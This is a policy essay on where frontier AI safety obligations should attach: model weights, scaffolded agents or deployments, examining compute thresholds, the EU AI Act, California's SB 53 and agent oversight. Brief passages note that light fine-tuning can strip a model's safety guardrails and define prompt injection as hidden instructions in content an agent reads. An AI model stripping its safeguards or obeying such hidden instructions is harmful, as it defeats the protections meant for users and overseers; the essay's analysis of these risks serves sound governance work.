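# Model weights, agents or deployments: what frontier AI safety obligations should attach to

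## Weights, agents, deployments, and what it means for a duty to attach to one

Frontier AI is the common name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which write software, work through long problems and drive programs that act on a user's behalf. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, notes that the European Union, California and New York all have laws that place safety duties on the companies developing these models. Depending on the place, a developer may have to publish risk assessments or report serious incidents.

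Any such law needs a rule for when the duties begin. Lawmakers can tie them to the trained model, to an agent built by connecting the model to tools, or to a deployment, meaning the particular job the agent does. Different people often control these things, and a harmless deployment can run on the same model as a dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call whether to regulate models or uses the key debate in frontier AI policy, though they prefer to regulate the company that develops the models.

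### From the weights outward

Weights are a file of numbers produced by training a neural network. The numbers start out more or less random, and a training program adjusts them, over a vast quantity of text, until the network predicts that text well. Further training then shapes the network into a useful assistant. To use the weights, a computer also needs the architecture, the exact specification of how the numbers combine to turn an input into an output. The weights and architecture together make up the model.

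The developer initially controls the model. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, explains that outsiders can only send requests to a closed model through an interface, while anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run, fine-tune or inspect them. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training. A new generation of weights takes months to produce, and a fine-tuned variant takes perhaps an afternoon. The weights normally don't change between rounds of training.

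On its own, a language model takes in text, predicts what comes next, and stops. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that acts on the prediction. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI that improves itself, uses both words for everything in an agent except the weights. That includes the system prompt (standing instructions that open every call to the model) and the code that carries out the model's requests to open a file or run a program, then returns the result to the model so the cycle can repeat. Whoever builds the agent writes the scaffold, and that need not be the model's developer. The base model in *SIA*, for example, is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Because a scaffold is ordinary text and code, a programmer can change it in minutes.

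An agent is a model combined with a scaffold and given a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for AI that can plan, work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little to no human oversight. A January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST (2026) similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Agents are now ordinary products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 that are both widely used and highly agentic. The seller of an agent controls it and can update it whenever the model or the scaffold changes. Some sellers train their own models, and Sexton notes that the models connected to agent platforms are only sometimes frontier models.

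A deployment is a model or agent at work in a particular setting. The setting determines the users, the permissions (such as access to a customer database or payment account), the number of copies running, and the safeguards, human or automatic. An administrator can easily change most of these. Laws differ on whether a developer that runs a model only for itself has deployed it. California's statute defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party. A New York State Senate bill, as introduced in 2025, also counted the developer's own use, except use reasonably required for training, development or evaluation.

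The outermost layer is use, the purpose that a deployment serves. End users ultimately decide this purpose, and it can change from one request to the next, so legal duties need a more stable basis. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", covers some of the ways people actually use a system that differ from that description.

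### Where the model stops

This vocabulary is tidier than the one in legislation. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of "AI model" and "AI system". They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and found the line between the two unclear. The EU AI Act's article of definitions, for example, has 68 numbered entries, including "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but none for "AI model" alone.

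Part of the trouble comes from earlier definitions of "model". Most official definitions descend from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which drew on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a "model" is a picture of the world that an agent consults before acting. The OECD kept that sense in 2019 and used "operational logic" for the part that turns inputs into outputs, but in 2022 it merged the two under "AI model". Sun and colleagues find five different senses of the word in the OECD's 2024 memorandum. The OECD also said it did not intend to settle who is liable for what. The EU then aligned its wording with the OECD's in a law that gives different duties to model makers and system makers.

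Sun and colleagues propose a deliberately narrow fix. They define a model as its trained parameters and their architecture. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. An agent is therefore always a system, and so is a plain chatbot. A part belongs to the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

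Fine-tuning adapters count as part of the model, even if the person who trained them has no connection with the original developer, because they are trained parameters that have no use on their own. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional parameters. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W.

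System prompts are text, so they are not part of the model. Much of what shapes a system's behaviour therefore lies outside the model, as the AlienChat case shows. AlienChat was a Chinese chatbot app that ran on another company's language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the model could already write explicit text and that the app merely exposed this ability. The court held them responsible because of what they had built around the model, including altered system prompts and the configuration of the safety constraints. They have appealed.

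A retrieval system searches a database while it runs and gives the model the documents it finds. The database holds data, so it belongs to the system rather than the weights. Training data is different because it shaped the weights. When Italy's data protection authority halted ChatGPT in 2023, its order applied to the service, although part of the complaint concerned personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, but did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from earlier training.

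Some output filters are hard to classify as inside or outside the model. A filter made of hand-written rules is plainly outside it, but many filters are small trained networks. Sun and colleagues answer "maybe" in one place to whether these are part of the model, and treat filters as system components in another. Their reasoning about adapters suggests a clearer answer, which is that trained parts belong to one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot do that job alone. A trained filter can usually run by itself, so it looks more like a second, smaller model inside the same system.

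Companies do not keep to the distinction between model and system in their own documents. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues accept this as long as someone identifiable bears each obligation. They also leave some questions open, including whether the tools available to an agent are part of the system. Their definition is workable, but it puts many of the parts that are easiest to change, such as prompts, tools and filters, outside the model, so a duty that applies only to the model will not cover changes to them.

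### The four parts of an obligation

"Regulating models" can mean several things, because an obligation has four parts. The trigger is the test for whether the obligation applies, the duty-holder is the person or company that must act, the content is what they must do, and the moment is when they must do it. Real laws can attach these parts to different layers. The examples in the table come from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier developers, and from the EU AI Act as the European Commission summarises it. The California trigger is a compute threshold whose definition the California Department of Technology must review every year. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out the timing of the transparency report.

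| Duty | Trigger | Duty-holder | Content | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report | Weights: more than 10^26 operations in training | Frontier developer | Publish a report on the model | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model |
| California: internal-use summary | Weights: the same threshold | Large frontier developer | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of the model | During internal use, with or without a release |
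| EU: high-risk systems | Use: sensitive areas such as law enforcement | Provider of the system | Risk management, logs, human oversight | Before the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU: AI-generated content | Use: generating or manipulating content | Deployer | Disclose that AI made the content | When people see the content |

California's internal-use duty is triggered by the computation used to produce the weights, but it requires the developer to report on a deployment. Similarly, the EU requires providers of the most capable general models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and its code of practice lists input and output filters, which are parts of a system under the definition above, among the suitable mitigations. Conversely, the European Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can help determine whether the model itself counts as posing systemic risk. It does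 not treat agents as a separate legal category, because the definitions of system and general-purpose model already cover them.

An opinion about where danger comes from therefore does not settle where the trigger should go. Someone who believes that most of the danger comes from scaffolds could still favour a trigger based on the weights that requires the developer to test the model inside the strongest scaffolds available.

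The terms for duty-holders are easy to confuse. In EU law, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether free or for payment. Putting a system into service under its own name also counts. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that uses a bought-in chatbot to answer its customers is a deployer, and the company that sold it the chatbot is a provider. If the seller built the chatbot on another firm's model, the seller is a "downstream provider", and the firm that trained the model is the provider of that model.

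Americans often use "deploy" and "deployer" differently from the EU. In SB 53, the developer "deploys" a model. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, sort the industry into seven kinds of actor, from chip makers to end users, and their "application deployers" are firms such as Cursor that turn models into products. Under EU law, most of those firms would be providers. The EU meaning is safer to keep because it separates the business that sells a system from the business that uses it. Curl and Rozenshtein advise legislators to pick the actor best placed to prevent a given harm. A model's developer can fix a weakness before hundreds of applications inherit it, but has little control over what any one of those applications does.

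### Two tests for a trigger

A trigger tracks hazard if it produces few misses and few false alarms. If H is the set of cases dangerous enough to deserve the duty and T is the set of cases in which the trigger is on, the miss rate is P(not T | H), the share of dangerous cases that escape the duty. The false-alarm rate is P(T | not H), the share of harmless cases that the duty catches. Moving a threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other. The right balance depends on the stakes, so if a miss could mean a catastrophe and a false alarm means some paperwork, a sensible legislator will accept many false alarms.

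A trigger resists evasion by a company that cares only about money if escaping the duty costs more than complying with it. The full cost of escape is the engineering work, any loss of performance or customers, and the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The cost of compliance depends on what the duty requires, so resistance to evasion depends on both the trigger and the duty. Few developers would cripple a product to avoid publishing a report, but many more might if the same trigger brought a licence requirement that delayed the launch by a year.

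The tests interact, because a trigger may separate dangerous cases from harmless ones very well when a legislature adopts it, then do worse every year as companies change what they do to avoid it. A miss rate calculated from past data covers only people who were not yet trying to avoid the rule.

### Four cases

In Case A, a developer runs many agents at once from one frontier model inside its own test environment. The model has not been released and has no customers. The EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so, read literally, it may not cover this model during its most intensive use. California's internal-use duty does cover this period.

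In Case B, a start-up runs many copies of a small open-weight model. Someone else trained the weights, using far too little computation to cross any frontier threshold. The start-up wrote the scaffold and decides how many copies to run and what they can access, so any danger comes mostly from choices made outside the model.

Case C is a frontier model that answers customers' questions for a business and has no tools, so it can only produce text. Its weights are as capable as those in case A, and any trigger based on weights will apply, even though this is about as low-risk as a deployment gets.

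Case D is a large open-weight model that an unknown third party has altered and posted online. Sun and colleagues note that light fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails using very little compute. The European Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that a modification may create a new model when it uses about a third of the original training compute. The altered version could therefore be much more dangerous than the original without legally being a new model. Even if it were a new model, nobody knows who would owe the duty.

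## Duties attached to model weights

Laws that attach duties to weights mostly use training compute as the trigger. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above 10^26. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also set a US federal reporting threshold at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

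### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For a standard language model, the estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the work per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

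Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of California's. To reach California's threshold of 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should count only those. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes one such model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. Using that total as N would considerably overstate the compute.

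Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieve. The Commission's examples assume that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the model above. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, so a developer that reports 8×10^24 operations in good faith may have exceeded the threshold.

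The EU expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. A provider that learns its model will cross the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training has not finished.

### What counts as training

SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. (In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards the better attempts.) The EU's rule is wider and counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines give examples of computation that counts and computation that doesn't.

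| Computation | Counts toward the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights merged into the model or used to start it | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety evaluations and other diagnostic tests | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
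| Training a separate model to score outputs | No |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns (distillation) | No |

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. Suppose the developer above has its model write 10 trillion tokens of practice material, then keeps the best tenth and trains on it. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so writing the material uses 8×10^24 FLOP, and training on the trillion tokens kept uses another 2.4×10^24. If the data stays private, the developer must count all 1.04×10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the EU threshold by itself. If the developer puts the data online, it counts only the 2.4×10^24 used for training, although the model is equally capable either way. The Commission makes this exception because nobody may be able to tell public synthetic text from other public text. SB 53's definition doesn't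 mention synthetic data.

A smaller problem arises when engineers abandon part of a faulty training run and resume from an earlier saved copy of the weights. The Commission's examples do not cover the abandoned part, which contributed nothing to the final weights but was not an experiment either.

A compute threshold is harder to apply to a model that keeps learning after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of one lifecycle, so the compute total never resets. Such a model could cross the threshold months after release, even if its behaviour barely changes that day. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total.

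Existing regimes also rely on developers' own figures, which regulators have no independent technical way to verify, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Cloud companies could confirm some of the totals from their records, but not for developers that own their chips.

### Which duties suit the weights

The duty that most clearly attaches to weights is securing them against theft. At two bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model is an 800-gigabyte file, small enough for a portable drive. A thief who copies it gets the result of the whole training run without the safeguards the developer runs around the model. The danger begins as soon as the weights exist, whether or not anybody has deployed them. The EU Act accordingly requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it.

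A duty to test before release also fits model weights, because one set of tests can inform every business that later builds on the model, and most of those businesses lack both the expertise and the access to test it themselves.

Developers need to know before training whether they have a duty to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can evaluate capabilities only afterwards and learn the number of users only after deployment. A duty to filter data therefore needs a trigger that can be estimated before training, such as compute.

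The remaining decision is whether to publish the weights. The EU threshold already has some bearing on this, because open-source general-purpose models are exempt from several of the Act's documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

### Whether training creates the danger

The argument for regulating model weights has three premises. Dangerous capabilities mostly form in training, so they go wherever the weights go. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a regulator has few to watch. And nobody can recall published weights, so any action meant to protect everyone has to come before release.

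The evidence for the first premise comes largely from scaling laws. Caputo explains that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers put more data and compute into pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Models with lower error tend to perform better on practical tasks, although the relationship is loose and some abilities have appeared that nobody forecast. A regulator can therefore use a compute budget as a rough early warning of a model's capabilities. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls compute a proxy for a proxy, because it stands in for capability, which itself stands in for risk.

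Reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and capability. They reason at length before answering, and tend to do better with more compute for that reasoning. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU, US and UK thresholds and finds that none of them covers inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they were right, the second model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU threshold.

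This is a serious objection to the 10^25 threshold but a weaker one to regulating weights. Developers teach models to reason well through reinforcement learning, which both laws count as training, and the resulting skill is in the weights. Someone who stole a reasoning model would get that skill too, and would pay only for the chips and electricity to use it. Inference compute and scaffolds can add a lot to what a model does, but tests of the weights can include generous amounts of both.

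### What a safeguard in the weights can do

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company had first removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%.

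A safeguard of this kind goes with every copy of the model. It needs no filter, no monitoring and no cooperation from whoever runs the copy, so it is one of the few protections a developer can give an open-weight model. It also had a real effect, doubling the failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%.

But the removal cut the new model's gain over its predecessor by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 it would otherwise have gained. This is probably because hacking draws on general programming skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and a model that has become much better at finding and fixing software faults will probably be better at exploiting them. Filtering should work better where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and easy to separate from useful knowledge. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back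 in, and the test scores don't measure how much that would cost.

The same release also shows that a compute threshold can miss large gains in capability. Maier says K3.1 Pro was built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included substantially more reinforcement learning. If so, hacking ability rose from 33% to 81% without a new pretraining run. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the two would count as the same model as long as the same provider did the extra training. A duty to reassess the model continuously would catch a change that a one-time duty, triggered by crossing the threshold, would miss.

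### How few companies a threshold catches

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for institutions to govern AI, presents it as a main advantage of a compute threshold that it would apply to few companies. Only a few could do frontier training runs at the time, and each did one or two a year. Universities, start-ups and ordinary software firms would fall far below the threshold and have no obligations under it.

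That advantage fades if the threshold stays fixed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it takes about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. The threshold will then cover many ordinary models, though it was meant for a few exceptional ones.

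Meanwhile, better training methods let small models match what only large ones could do a few years earlier. A model can then fall below the threshold despite being as capable as one the law used to cover, which is the opposite error. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year (a round number for illustration), a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about 25 months. A fixed threshold can therefore produce more false alarms and more misses at the same time. Raising it reduces the false alarms but adds to the misses.

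The price of computing power has also historically fallen steeply, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, so over time more developers can afford a training run of any fixed size.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and the models that people can train below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many small clusters, threatens the first condition, and cheaper training threatens the second.

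Whether a small model that matches an old frontier model is a concern depends on the threshold's purpose. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission reads this as a moving standard, so a model with the abilities of the 2023 frontier no longer qualifies. A moving standard makes sense if the aim is to catch models whose abilities nobody yet understands. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that US chemicals law works in a similar way, treating any substance missing from the regulator's list as new. A moving standard makes less sense if the concern is a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, because that ability is just as dangerous in a small model as in a large one unless defences have improved.

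Regulators can update the number, but they often do so slowly. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the US controlled exports of supercomputers by their theoretical speed. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls largely ineffective for several years.

The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to spare their own companies. The Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to an update.

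California legislators tried two ways to keep their definition of a covered model from becoming outdated. The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a bill that the governor later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. The performance clause would have reduced the risk of missing capable models trained with less compute. The final version dropped that clause and added a condition that training must cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded more models as compute became cheaper and so reduced the risk of covering models unnecessarily.

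### Release as the last chance

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them, copy them and run them on private hardware. If a dangerous flaw turns up later, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot delete existing copies or make people switch. With a closed model, the developer can add a filter the same day, suspend particular users or shut the service down. The irreversibility argument therefore applies mainly to open release and theft, and is a much weaker reason to require the developer of a closed model to meet its duties before launch.

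For open models, this is the strongest of the three premises, because a developer that wrongly withholds weights can publish them later, but one that wrongly publishes them cannot take them back. Several people who commented on a draft of the California report argued that open release drives innovation and makes AI safer and more transparent. Withholding weights for a time would mostly delay those benefits, not prevent them.

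A harder objection is that holding back a model protects very little if another company, perhaps in another country, has already published a comparable one. Ansari cites work by Gomes concluding that restrictions on open-weight models only move the risk elsewhere unless governments also govern the hardware. The value of a pre-release duty therefore depends on how far ahead the regulated developers are, and is greatest for a model that can do something no downloadable model can do yet.

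Testers also have to judge the model with the tools available at the time. A model that looks safe in 2026 may become dangerous in 2027, when someone else connects it to a better scaffold. This is a reason to leave a wide margin of safety before publishing weights, especially since nobody can undo the release.

### Using dangerous capability as the trigger

If compute is only a stand-in for capability, the obvious alternative is to measure capability directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each already adopted a framework that calls for stronger security and deployment controls when a model reaches a defined capability.

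Governments have also used capability to decide which models to cover. Executive Order 14110 included a broad definition covering models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, yet it is among the most advanced models of its kind. The executive order dealt with such models more crudely, by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

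A capability trigger would track danger better than a compute trigger if capabilities could be measured well, but it is notoriously hard to write a test that captures what a general-purpose model can do. A low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The results also come after training, too late to trigger a duty to filter the training data. However, Bommasani and colleagues observe that outsiders can sometimes repeat a capability test, while checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's chips.

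The deeper problem is one of incentives. Suppose thorough testing costs a developer t and has a probability p of finding a dangerous capability. Finding it is worth V to the developer, which can fix the problem and avoid lawsuits, but it also triggers duties that cost K. The expected gain from testing is

p(V − K) − t.

If K is larger than V, this is always negative and falls further as p rises, so the developer has less reason to look the more it suspects that there is something to find.

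No one has measured how strongly this affects AI developers. The closest evidence in the California report concerns an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found widespread "null compliance", meaning that companies did nothing and nobody could tell whether they had broken the rule. Moonshot, by contrast, measured its model's hacking ability and published an unflattering result, but no legal duty depended on the number, so K was close to zero.

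### Compute as a first filter

Compute thresholds are most defensible in a limited role. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should not be used alone, and that it may work best as a cheap initial screen for models that deserve a closer look. Ansari, a critic of the thresholds, also accepts them as a pre-screen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes that governments be able to pause AI development, keeps compute as the main trigger and uses capability tests to adjust the threshold over time.

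Under this arrangement, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must test it, and whether heavier duties apply depends on the results. This solves much of the incentive problem, because developers can no longer avoid the heavier duties by choosing not to test.

The EU's rebuttal procedure is a version of this. A provider above 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it has to supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. A provider therefore gains nothing by not testing, but a low score can help it win an exemption. This gives it a reason to test badly, so somebody other than the provider should run or check the tests.

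A first filter has one weakness that later tests cannot repair, since nobody is obliged to test the models below it. If c is the threshold and H the set of dangerous models, the miss rate of the whole arrangement is

P(C < c | H) + P(C ≥ c and the test finds nothing | H).

Suppose 20 models are dangerous. Four fall below the threshold and are never tested, and the tests miss two of the other 16, so six models (30%) go undetected. Even perfect tests would leave the four below the threshold (20%) undetected. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is meant to catch some of these, and a scientific panel can alert it to them, but only if someone notices them first.

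The threshold should therefore be low if crossing it brings only a modest duty to test and report, and higher if the duties are expensive. The complaint that 10^25 now catches too many models may be a reason to make the initial duties less expensive or the rebuttal quicker, rather than to raise the threshold. According to Bertuzzi, experts including Yoshua Bengio support both a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism.

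### The four cases

A compute trigger works well in Case A, the unreleased frontier model whose developer runs many agents internally. It applies before any release, and duties to secure and test the weights address real dangers. The EU's exclusion for models still in development may exempt this model, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that companies never release. Even where the trigger applies, it does not depend on how many agents are running or what they can reach.

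Neither threshold covers Case B, the start-up running many copies of a small open-weight model. The model's original developer may owe some basic duties in the EU, where the Commission generally treats a language model above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose. But that developer does not control the start-up's agents. A capability trigger might apply to the model if testers ran a similar number of copies in a similar scaffold, but they would have to do so before the start-up's product existed.

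Duties attached to model weights cover the customer-service chatbot in Case C even though it poses little risk. This adds little burden, because the model's developer has to meet the duties only once and the business that runs the chatbot has none. The weights behind the chatbot are also just as worth stealing as those in Case A.

In Case D, where a stranger has altered a large open-weight model and posted it online, a weights-based duty can help only if it applied before the original release. The law can require the original developer to anticipate such changes. Executive Order 14110 covered models that could easily be modified to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer supplied them with safeguards. A pre-release test based on the same principle would have the developer remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on dangerous material, and then measure what it can do.

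## Duties attached to scaffolded agents

The start-up in Case B runs many copies of a small open-weight model that falls below every training-compute threshold. Its product is risky because of what the agents can access and how little anyone monitors them. A rule that applied to agents would start from their access and oversight. It would also put most of the duties on whoever builds or runs the agent, who may have had no part in training the model.

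### What an agent-level trigger could measure

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal). The action-space grows as the agent's access extends from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) to the organisation's own systems and then to outside services, and as it gains permission to change data as well as read it.

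An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how often a person steps in. At the lowest level, a human approves every action. At the next level, the agent needs approval only for significant steps, such as making a payment. Above that, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as deleting a database. At the highest level, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its work afterwards.

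A regulator has to test an agent to learn its capabilities, but can largely read its permissions from its configuration. The exception is a computer-use agent, which operates a browser and a computer much as a person would. Its configuration might list only one tool, yet it can do almost anything online that its user can.

A trigger could also measure how long agents run unsupervised and how many copies run at once. If n copies each take r actions an hour for h hours, and people review a share s of those actions, the number nobody reviews is

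U = n × r × h × (1 − s).

If 500 copies of an agent each took 60 actions an hour, they would take 240,000 actions in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each action could check 2,880 in that time, or 1.2%. This hypothetical example shows why IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale. Counting actions also avoids having to decide what counts as one agent. Agents can call other agents as tools, so an agent supervising 20 specialists could count as one agent or as 21.

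The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of their severity, since thousands of database lookups may matter less than one bank transfer. IMDA therefore also considers whether an action is reversible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) argues that most agents have similar architectures, and that their legal position depends on their field, their external actions and whose rights those actions affect. It advises providers to begin with a full inventory of actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Much of that inventory describes the deployment, so an agent-level trigger for duties will probably also have to include some facts about the setting.

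### Why the agent might be the right unit

The argument for agent-level duties begins with the premise that an AI does harm only by acting on something, and its tools and permissions determine what it can act on. Weights do nothing on their own, so the agent is the smallest unit whose behaviour anyone can assess.

The first premise holds for harm that an AI does itself, but not for harm it helps a person do. A model with no tools can still explain how to make a weapon or talk somebody into a bad decision. Agent-level duties therefore suit cyberattacks and loss of control better than they suit biological weapons or manipulation.

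The second premise is mostly right. A model with read-only access to a customer database cannot corrupt it. But an agent may be able to do more than its permissions allow, because software has faults and a capable agent may find them.

The agent may be the smallest unit worth assessing, but the result holds only for conditions like those of the test. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates this. Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending business to run, and it lost money. Months later the company tried again with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent as chief executive, and the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An assessor who had watched it only at Anthropic would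 have badly misjudged how it would perform at the newspaper.

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for regulating technical artifacts, meaning models and systems, as though each had a stable risk identifiable before sale. An agent's risk changes whenever it gets a new tool or enters a new environment, but the duties attached to it may not. This criticism counts against compute thresholds, but it also applies to agent-level rules, because agents are artifacts too. A law that certified agents once, before sale, would repeat the mistake. An agent-level rule avoids it only if the rule adjusts those duties as the agent's permissions change.

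### Agents under the EU AI Act

The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so its rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models both apply to them. Nannini and colleagues point out that when a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the law treats the model and the agent as two regulated objects.

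If autonomy and tool use lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, the provider must consider the model's use in agents when managing that risk. A property that matters mainly in agents can therefore trigger a duty, but the duty falls on the developer of the weights.

On the system side, the Act bans harmful manipulation, and since 2 August 2026 its transparency rules have applied to agents that deal with people or generate content. The stricter requirements apply only to systems classed as high-risk because of their purpose, and start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A coding agent with access to a company's servers may be able to take a very wide range of actions and still not be classed as high-risk.

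Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap in human oversight even for high-risk agents. The provider must design the agent so that people can oversee it, and may leave some oversight measures to the deployer. The deployer must assign competent staff, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to carry out the provider's more complex measures.

There is a similar gap for misuse. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) note in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that only model providers must address malicious misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. The Act lists only older attacks, such as data poisoning, and doesn't name prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent will read.

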